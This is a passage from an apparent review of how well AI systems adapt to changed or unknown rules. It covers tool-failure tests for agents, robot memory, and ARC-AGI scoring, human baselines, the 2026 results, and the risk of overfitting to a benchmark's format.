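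The study also found that models with higher average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, including AIME 2025 and Humanity's Last Exam, tended to have higher average scores on card sorting and two other psychological tests. The correlation between the two averages was 0.86. This is weak evidence about card sorting itself, because the study covered only ten models and the figure combines three tests, but it gives no support to the idea that training for hard problems makes models less flexible.

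### Agents whose tools stop working

An AI agent can face the same problem at work when a tool it relies on fails. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools for scheduling meetings. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without notice during a session of up to 90 turns. Calls to the other groups returned only a failure message. Ye saved each session before a change and continued it in several ways, including one with no change, to isolate the effect of the change.

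Ye's accuracy measure takes the share of calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplies these shares. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it completes every task. The table therefore also gives the share of turns on which the agent completed the task.

| Model | Completed, no change | Completed, after a switch to a group that had never worked before | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, with advice |
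|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 had one of the lowest accuracy scores but the best completion rate after the switch, because it usually called the working group along with others, which wastes calls but protects against failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to choose one group early and stay with it, which worked well or badly depending on the group. The four models' completion rates after the switch ranked in the same order as their scores on a general capability index, so here too the more capable models adapted better.

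The advice in the last column was to reuse the last tool that had succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. With it, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved greatly, which shows that they could track which tools worked but had been following a different policy. The other two barely improved. Lost information can't explain their failures, because every agent kept its full history, including the failure messages.

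GPT-5.5's policy also depended on how the instructions described the tools. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, it called all five groups on every turn when they were described as parts of one service, but about one when they were described as rival providers.

### A robot with out-of-date memories

Stored experience can mislead a system more directly if the system keeps acting on verdicts given before the rule changed. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that had to learn from yes-or-no verdicts where a person wanted things put. If the method had a stored verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it relied on that verdict. Otherwise it combined memory with general rules, giving more weight to whichever had better predicted earlier verdicts.

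The researchers scored each job as 1 for an acceptable action, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no action. When scenes recurred and the person's requirement stayed the same, the method averaged 0.650 and a simpler system that used only memory averaged 0.597. After an unannounced change in the requirement, the method averaged 0.298 and the simpler system 0.317. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on memories from the old rule. The gap is small, however, and on another set of simulated sites the method still scored higher after the change, at 0.372 to 0.351.

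They then had the method delete old approvals of an action once the person rejected it in a similar scene. After a rule change, this version scored 0.378, up from 0.351, while a system that knew the true rule scored 0.883, so the deletions closed only about 5% of the gap. Some of the remaining gap came from limited feedback and perception errors, which also lowered scores when the rule stayed the same.

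In one demonstration, a robot had to put a bowl on a white plate for six jobs and on a blue plate for the next six. It chose correctly in all five of the early jobs it completed. After the change, it put the bowl on the white plate three times and failed to find the bowl in the other three jobs. Stored memories did not cause these failures, because no scene was close enough to an earlier one for a specific memory to determine its choice. The robot could ask for help, but it did so only when its confidence was between 25% and 75%, and after three rejections it was still about 84% confident.

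Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with two language-model agents. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 100% on FrontierMath Tier 4. One kept examples and editable notes, and the other used the memory system of an existing robot assistant called CarryOn.

| Comparison | Accepted jobs, fixed rule | Accepted jobs, after a change | Wrong actions, after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
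| CRAFT's method / agent with notes | 51 / 49 of 60 | 21 / 23 of 30 | 9 / 4 |
| CRAFT's method / agent with CarryOn's memory | 56 / 49 of 60 | 17 / 22 of 30 | 9 / 5 |

In both comparisons, the method that did better under a fixed rule did worse than the other after the rule changed. This is what we would expect if a method can be skilled without being adaptable, but each comparison included only three sequences with a change. The language-model agents also lost jobs because of a 60-second time limit, which probably lowered their scores under fixed rules. An old rule and a new one sometimes allow the same action, so a successful job does not prove that an agent had found the new rule.

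### How much evidence should overturn a rule

A solver that keeps to an old rule after one bad result may be reasoning well, since feedback can be wrong and tools can fail temporarily. How long it should keep to the rule depends on how often it expects rules to change. CRAFT's rule learner assumes that 5% of verdicts are wrong. Before each job, it also moves 0.2% of its belief back to its starting assumptions, which amounts to expecting a change about once in 500 jobs.

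Suppose such a learner considers only two rules, "white plate" and "blue plate", and starts out thinking them equally likely. After a long run of success with white, it is about 99.9% sure of the white rule, or odds of 999 to 1. A rejection is 19 times as likely under the blue rule (0.95/0.05), so the odds fall to about 53 to 1. Its confidence in white is about 98% after one rejection, 72% after two and 12% after three. If it instead moved 10% of its belief back before each job, a single rejection would lower its confidence to about 50%.

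The real robot considered many more rules, and its confidence fell more slowly. But the calculation shows that a learner can weigh each verdict correctly and still be slow to switch because it assumes that changes are rare. That assumption poorly suited a demonstration in which the rule changed after six jobs.

Caution is a much weaker excuse in card sorting, because the feedback is always correct and the instructions mention that the rule may change. One rejection is enough to exclude a rule when the card matches on only one feature, so GLM 4.5V's repeated use of excluded rules was a failure of reasoning. Ye's agents had no such assurance, and retrying a failed tool once or twice would have been sensible. But caution can't explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite left out the working group on 57% of turns in a 25-turn stretch after the switch to a new group.

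Ye suggests a further test in which tools sometimes fail by chance, so a single failure doesn't show that the rule has changed. Testers could also vary how often the rule changes. A solver that weighs evidence well should wait longer to switch when chance failures are common and switch sooner when rule changes are common. A solver that perseverates would be slow to switch in both cases.

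## Tests in which the rules must be discovered

In card sorting, the player knows what counts as a right answer and has only three or four possible rules to choose from. The ARC-AGI tests give the solver much less information. Chollet released the first version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. In versions 1 and 2, the solver infers a rule from a few examples. In version 3, the solver must discover a game's rules and goal by playing it.

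### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has a few pairs of grids. Each grid has up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten possible colours. A hidden rule turns the input grid of each pair into the output grid, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new input. Here is a simple invented example.

| Pair | Input | Output | Rules the pair excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A red 2 by 2 square on the left and one blue cell on the right | The red square alone | Keep the smallest shape |
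| 2 | One red cell on the left and a blue 2 by 2 square on the right | The blue square alone | Keep red shapes; keep the shape on the left |
| 3 | Two joined green cells and a line of three yellow cells | The yellow line alone | Keep squares; delete single cells |

The simplest rule that fits all three pairs is to keep the largest shape. If the new input contains an orange cross of five cells, a red 2 by 2 square and a single blue cell, the answer is the cross alone. Goodman's puzzle applies here too, because "keep the largest shape unless it is orange" fits the examples equally well, so the test relies on solvers preferring simple rules about objects.

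Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the solution to one does not solve the next. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly for years. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using each puzzle's examples. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

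ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with several steps, or shapes that act as symbols. People take about 30 seconds on a typical version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on one from version 2. The winning competition entries solved 24% of the private version 2 puzzles in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The designers think that training on huge numbers of similar puzzles helped AI systems master both versions.

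### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can decide what to try, which a grid puzzle doesn't require because all its evidence is available at the start. The test consists of 135 turn-based games in which nothing changes until the player acts. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. The standard prompt for a model contains the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for replying, but no description of what winning involves.

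In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones add mechanics. The first level of ar25 involves mirrored movement, and the second adds an axis of reflection that the player can move.

To restrict the games to core knowledge, the designers leave out words, numbers, pictures of real things, such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They give each game a four-character code and keep its informal name secret, because a name could hint at the goal.

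They also checked that players could not win by luck. A player making random moves had to fail every level after the first in a run of up to a million steps. The first level can be easier, and in ls20 a random player wins it about once in 355 attempts.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which have a small risk of leaking because the models run on their developers' servers. The other 55 are fully private and reserved for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

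### How the score works

The score compares the number of moves an AI makes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h moves and the AI finishes in a moves, the level score is

s = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

If people need 10 moves and the AI needs 20, the AI scores (10/20)², or 25%, on that level. Only moves that affect the game count, so a player can think between them for any length of time. An unfinished level scores zero. In official tests, a run ends once the AI has used five times as many moves on a level as people need, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4%.

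The published descriptions disagree about the maximum score for a level. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives a range of 0% to 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives a maximum of 1.15, and the release notes for ARC Prize's software record an increase in the cap "from 100% to 115%". The maximum is therefore very probably 115%, which a player reaches by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline.

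Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the game score is the weighted average. ARC Prize's own examples have five levels, but the real games have at least six. Suppose an AI plays a six-level game like this:

| Level | Baseline moves | AI's moves | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 2 |
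| 3 | 15 | 10 | 115% (225% before the cap) | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 5 |
| 6 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 6 |

The weights add up to 21, and the game score is 59.6%. With the paper's formula it would be slightly higher, at 62.0%. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels finished, here 15/21, or 71.4%, so very efficient play on early levels cannot make up for later levels that the AI never finished. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

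Finishing only the first level gives a very low score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first of seven levels in ka59 in 37 moves and scored 2.04% for the game. That level counts for 1/28 of the game's score, so the model must have scored about 57% on it, which implies a human baseline of about 28 moves.

### What "humans score 100%" means

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, it announced that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%. Only the AI figure comes from the scoring formula. The human figure means that people can finish every game. About ten members of the public tried each game once, and ARC Prize revised or dropped any game in which fewer than two of them completed every level.

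A game can pass this test even if most people can't finish it. If one person in five can finish a game, there is about a 62% chance that at least two out of ten people will.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed every level of a public game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the same game logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48% under the official formula. OpenAI was defending its own model's score, so it had an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is plausible given how many attempts fell short. The average would probably be lower on the harder private games.

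The 48% would presumably have been higher if people had been given more time and better reasons to persist. They played in 90-minute sessions and earned $5 for each game they finished, which gave them a reason to leave a hard game and try another. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes.

ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values when the number of finishers is even. People who gave up earlier don't count, so the baseline on a late level comes only from the more successful players. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level at about the typical pace of those who finished it, which is far better than the average tester but not as good as the best.

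At launch, the baseline was stricter because it used the second-best player's number of moves, and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules on 14 April, partly because a lucky early choice in one level could determine the smallest possible number of moves. It reports that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

ARC-AGI-2 had the same gap between what people can solve and what the average person does solve. Testing showed that people could solve every puzzle, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that ARC Prize's website lists average human performance as 60%.

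A forum user, momom2, called the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to get a striking result. The criticism is fair to the slogan, which compares an average with a standard. It is less fair to the test itself, because ARC Prize published its rules for choosing games and calculating scores, and the AI systems of March 2026 were far behind even OpenAI's estimate of 48%.

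### Scores from March to December 2026

The March figures below come from the 20 April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, released after the scoring change. The 0.26% in the launch announcement predates the change. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, a second official harness, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

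| Date | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | Semi-private | 0.40% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.20% |
| March | Grok-4.20 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.10% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.18% |
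| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

A model that scores below 1% may still have finished some levels. If each semi-private game had seven levels, a model could score 0.43% by finishing the first level of about seven of the 55 games in as many moves as people take, or of about 26 games in twice as many moves. Either way, it would have learned almost nothing about the later levels, which carry most of the marks.

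These early results are the best support so far for the claim that a model can be good at hard problems without being adaptable. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, while the closely related GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% on the games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the games puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

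OpenAI found that much of the model's low score came from the standard harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and its oldest moves when the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still below the estimated 48% for the average tester. The model was therefore weaker at games than at mathematics, but by less than the official score suggested.

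By September the gap had almost closed. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Across all settings for how long the model reasons, its scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with that harness and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one.

ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal reports these scores for the newest models, presumably on the semi-private games:

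| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Tufa Labs, which won the separate competition, scored 72.56% with a system that runs offline. So by the end of the year, several developers had systems that could learn most of these games from scratch, and the best models had nearly the same scores when they used the Provider Adapter.

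### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examines 160 replays to find out why the models did so badly. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. By its sixth move in cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen one action turn the container and another apply the paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored 0%.

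The models also mistook the games for ones from their training, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a puzzle about key combinations, as the bat-and-ball game Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. The designers had removed cultural symbols from the games, but a slight visual resemblance was enough for a model to assume a familiar game's rules.

Sometimes a model finished a level with a false theory of the rules. Opus 4.7 thought that clicking in the game ka59 teleported its character, and the first level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 decided that it had to click on each target to fill it, and never recovered. Earlier success similarly misled people in Luchins's water-jug experiment.

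Opus 4.7 tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory early and acting on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to use it. In ar25 it described the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of working out what the mirror implied.

This analysis does not count how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5's official runs contained no visible reasoning, so the staff studied separate runs in which they prompted it to explain itself. OpenAI's later discovery about the standard harness suggests another explanation for some of the failures. A model that loses its private reasoning after every move has to work out the game again each time, which could explain why GPT-5.5 kept returning to ideas it had already considered. This is a poorer explanation for Opus 4.7's behaviour in ka59, where the model held on to a wrong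 theory.

### How GPT-6 Astra succeeded

GPT-6 Astra's replays show a model turning what it saw into a compact description of the game. It invented a shorthand for objects, positions and plans, and carried these notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize gives several examples:

| Astra's note | Game | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1 | s5i5 | Change the lengths of the mechanisms in colours 8 and 10, in this order |
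| 9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11) | s5i5 | Where to click for each operation |
| Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west | wa30 | The turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player is facing |

Notes like these are useful because they separate the state of the game from the operations that change it. A player who knows both can work out the result of a sequence of moves before making them. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the operations but had not connected them to a goal.

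ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program to find a route. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is close to what Ying and colleagues mean by an adaptive world model, since Astra extended its model as new mechanics appeared and checked it against observations.

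The replays do not prove that the notes caused the success. ARC Prize selected the examples, it had seen similar notes from other models, and it did not report a trial in which Astra played without notes. Two other systems provide some evidence that the notes helped. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% with the standard harness. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This raised the score somewhat but is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

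*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so recording rules explicitly may help without being the main cause.

Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when run with the Provider Adapter at its maximum reasoning setting. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after AI systems could finish the games, but it found that leading models generally needed no more moves than people once they had worked out a game's mechanics. The score doesn't show how large Astra's lead was, because finishing a level in half the baseline number of moves earns the same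 115% as finishing it in 90% of that number.

The comparison slightly favours Astra, because the human testers earned their bonus for finishing games, however many moves they took. Moves are also only one measure of efficiency, and cost is another. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus.

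## The objection that adaptability can be trained for

The case for testing AI with new rules depends on premise 4, that nobody can prepare a system for tasks that nobody foresaw. Critics can accept this premise and still deny that any real test consists of such tasks. Every test has a format, and once testers publish it, developers can foresee a lot about tasks they have never seen. They can then train a system on thousands of similar tasks to get a high score for adaptability, just as they can for mathematics.

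Each ARC grid puzzle has its own rule, but developers know in advance from the shared format that the private puzzles will use small grids in ten colours, a few examples and a rule about something like shape or symmetry. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the solver always has to find the simplest rule that fits, and that there is always a single correct answer. It argues that a system can therefore solve the puzzles without exploring. The games of ARC-AGI-3 require exploration, but they also have a fixed format, with the same grid size, the same few controls and levels that start easy and get harder.

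### How practice covers a format

In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes a simple way to prepare a model for a puzzle format without seeing any private puzzles:

1. A language model invents a new puzzle in the same style. For example, it might write a short program that keeps the largest shape in a grid and reflects it, then run the program on random grids to produce examples.
2. The model tries to solve the puzzle from the examples, writing out its reasoning.
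3. A checker compares each answer with the correct output and discards the failures.
4. The developers train the model on the reasoning behind the correct answers.
5. The improved model starts again at step 1.

ARC Prize thinks this loop could produce millions of puzzles, enough to leave a model with little or nothing to work out on the test. Researchers have already used part of the loop on a small scale. SOAR, which won second prize for papers in the 2025 competition, trains a language model on records of the model's own searches for solutions. ARC Prize (2025) reports that SOAR scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a set of ready-made solutions.

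The more rules a format allows, the harder it is for the loop to cover them by practice, and the number of possible rules grows quickly with their length. In an invented example, every rule is a chain of three operations from a list of 50, such as "reflect" or "recolour". This gives 50³, or 125,000, rules, so a million random puzzles would include each rule about eight times on average and miss only about 0.03% of them. With chains of five operations, there are 312.5 million rules, and a million puzzles would cover about 0.3% of them.

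The move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 is consistent with this, because the format stayed the same while the rules gained more steps. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winning system of 2024 scored 56.0% on the first version and 2.5% on the second, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 53.0% to 3.0%. The second version is harder for people too, but their average accuracy fell only from 76% to 60%, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Familiarity with the format was not enough for the systems of early 2025 to do well on the second version.

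The same loop could work for games, since the program that runs a game can also check whether the player has won. AI can already write such games. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 games with ARC Prize's software, each with a program that generates levels and another that solves them. The games were meant for testing, but a developer could use the same method to make training material.

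### Overfitting to tasks and to formats

A system overfits when it learns details of its training material that do not carry over to new cases. ARC Prize distinguishes overfitting to particular tasks from overfitting to a domain, here meaning a test's format.

To demonstrate overfitting to tasks, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people made. The program learns nothing about the games and would be useless on any other. A private test set protects well against this, because nobody has recorded the right moves for its games.

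Overfitting to a format is harder to prevent. A developer can train a model on many imitation games, or write a harness with strategies suited to such games. The resulting skill carries over to the private games because they share the format, but it may carry over to little else. A high score on a private set can therefore be weak evidence of how the system would handle a different kind of task, even if the system memorised no answers.

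ARC Prize found evidence of such familiarity when it checked the results of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model received the grids as arrays of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses to display them. Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both digits correctly about once in 90 tries.

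So ARC puzzles were almost certainly well represented in the model's training. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so this could have happened without anyone at Google trying to raise the score. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that they cannot determine whether the overfitting was accidental or deliberate, or how much it helped. Knowing that 3 is green does not help a model solve a puzzle. The colour code shows that the model had seen the format many times, but not what it had learned from it.

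Models also appear to have memorised particular puzzles. Poetiq, which builds software to improve other companies' models, found that many models did significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, as reported in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

### A harness built on three games

Developers can also prepare the software around a model, called a harness. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 while they could see only three of its games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University let a model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game tr87 without this harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

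ARC Prize concludes that success with a purpose-built harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. These two results poorly support that conclusion, because the harness worked on tr87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had seen. It failed on another new game, but only two of 14 people finished that one. The experiment better supports ARC Prize's other conclusion, that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and use the controls well enough to win. Without the harness, the model lacked a good way to use what it had seen.

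*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) measures more directly which parts of a hand-built system carry over to new games. Before a language model sees a frame, a program computes geometric facts, such as which areas are connected, and guesses each object's role, such as which one the player controls. On 23 games that Banwait had set aside while building it, the program reconstructed the grid and its geometry without error, but its guesses about roles were right only 6% to 50% of the time. The program could handle the geometry in any game because it is part of the format, but roles differ from game to game, so the system still had to discover them by acting.

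Later harnesses raised scores on the public games much further. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on them with the harness in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), up from 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test. Because the builders could study all 25 public games, results like this can't show how much of the gain is specific to those games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which presents another harness, calls the private set the decisive test of whether its tools are general or have indirectly adapted to the public games.

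### How testers try to stay ahead

ARC Prize's main defence is to make the private games unlike the public ones. The private games use a wider range of mechanics and share few of them with the public games. ARC Prize also publishes far fewer examples than before. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one.

Competitors' experience suggests that this makes the public games a poor guide to the private ones. The third-placed entrant at the competition's June milestone told ARC Prize that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard. Banwait's finished system averaged 63.5% in one pass over the public games but scored 16.53% on the hidden ones.

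However, that gap has several causes. The hidden games are harder, and the competition's formula gives late levels more weight than Banwait's average does. The system also had nine hours for 55 hidden games, while an earlier version had needed more than eight hours for the 25 public ones. Because the private games are both less familiar and harder, a lower score on them is not enough to show that a system was overfitted. To show that, testers would need private games on which people do as well as they do on the public ones.

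Publishing few examples stops developers from training on thousands of official games, but 25 games are enough for a language model to generate similar ones.

A more radical defence is to have a program generate the rules, so that not even the testers know them in advance. But developers can then train for the generator itself. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, generated endless new arithmetic questions from nine kinds of rule change, and a developer who knew the nine could train a model on all of them. A broader generator would be harder to train for, but its tasks might be impossible or unreasonably hard for people.

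In *Continual-ARC*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 19% of the levels in the first 22 AI-written games, compared with 28% in ARC Prize's public games. It solved no levels in eight of the new games, which the researchers then made easier. No person had played the new games, so the lower score might reflect unfamiliar rules, harder levels or poor design. Several were versions of well-known puzzles, which a model may have seen in training.

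ARC Prize's remaining defence is a rule about whose scores count. Its official results are for general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the test, while the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels the competition entries as purpose-built. This follows Chollet's idea of developer-aware generalisation. ARC Prize can enforce the rule for harnesses because it runs the tests, but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, and the Gemini 3 episode showed how little it can learn about that data from outside. ARC Prize promises only to discount targeted preparation "to the extent possible".

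### The competition systems of 2025 and 2026

The competition entries best show what preparation can achieve, because their builders openly prepare for the test. Entrants submit systems that run offline on limited hardware, and winners must publish their methods.

The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, relied on training a small language model, with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on many synthetic look-alike puzzles. It also used test-time training. NVIDIA says the model beat far larger and more expensive ones. It still solved only 24.03% of the private puzzles.

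Two other small systems help show what such practice adds. CompressARC has no prior training and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% in 2026. A model that small cannot hold much general knowledge, so most of its score presumably came from training on puzzles.

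Training on many synthetic puzzles did not guarantee a high score. The entry in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) drew on a collection of almost 96,000 synthetic puzzles, other generated puzzles and 1,920 real ones. Models trained on two of its mixtures scored 28.47% and 28.06%. Some of the training ran on consumer graphics cards, so a better-funded team might have gained more from the same puzzles.

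The leading systems of 2026 worked differently. Frieder describes one built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. For a grid puzzle, several agents separately write programs to turn each input into its output and test them on the examples. Another component then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In the games, each agent tries a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules, and keeps reusable scripts alongside its notes.

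| System | Year | How it prepares | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 2025 | No earlier training | 4% |
| NVARC | 2025 | Synthetic puzzles, then each test puzzle's examples | 24.03% |
| *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* | 2026 | Real and synthetic puzzles | 28.47% |
| 76-million-parameter model | 2026 | Trained from scratch | 35.69% |
| Frieder's system | 2026 | General language model, with further training on recorded agent runs | 87.22% |

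The jump from about 36% to 87% is too large to be explained by differences in the puzzles and hardware, though those differences mean the scores are not strictly comparable. The jump came with the use of a large general model that writes and tests programs, so practice on puzzles only partly explains the success. Qwen's training may also have included ARC puzzles, as Gemini 3's evidently did.

Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the hidden games, and its agents did not change the model's weights while playing. Before the competition, Frieder had recorded agents at work and used the recordings for reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely. Only one of the submissions selected for the games used the resulting weights, and it did so only for the last three of its nine hours.

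Banwait's system used the same language model, type of graphics card and time limit, and scored 16.53%. The difference between 16.53% and 75.56% must come from the builders' work, but not all of that work made the system better at learning rules. Frieder compressed the model and sped up its output so that many agents could play at once, which matters a great deal under a time limit. A competition score therefore reflects both adaptability and speed on one machine.

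Hand-built tools help little without a capable model. Banwait's first attempt adapted an open harness called Prime Agent, whose makers report a score of 95.5% on the public games using Claude Opus 5. The adapted version, using an open model, never scored above 0.27% on the hidden games. Tufa Labs, which led at the June milestone with 1.21%, told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools had made its model play worse. It credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the board as an image. Its score reached 72.56% by the end of the competition.

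### Preparation or ability

Commercial models improved even more than the competition entries, from at most 0.50% in March to 99.9% in September. Preparation could explain part of this, because three games had been public since July 2025, developers can mass-produce imitations of them, and a high score is good publicity. ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

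One result in that report is consistent with heavy practice. ARC Prize found that Astra, using the Provider Adapter, scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none", only slightly below its best score. ARC Prize had argued that dense practice would reduce the need to work things out during a test. But Astra may have scored well without such practice, since it could still learn from its moves and write notes as it played. In the standard harness, Astra scored only 35.2% at the same setting, compared with 62.7% at the maximum.

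General ability must also have contributed. Over the same months OpenAI's models became much better at research mathematics, which practice on grid games would not produce. The private games were designed to be unlike the public ones. OpenAI showed in July that some of the low early scores were due to memory settings rather than the models themselves. On this evidence the rise probably reflects both practice and general ability, but nobody outside the companies can say in what proportion.

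A developer could settle the question by training one of two copies of a model on imitation games, then giving both copies the private games and a test of rule learning in a very different format, such as sorting cards described in text. If the training improved only the game scores, it mostly taught the model the format of the games. If it improved the scores on both tests, the model learned something more general.

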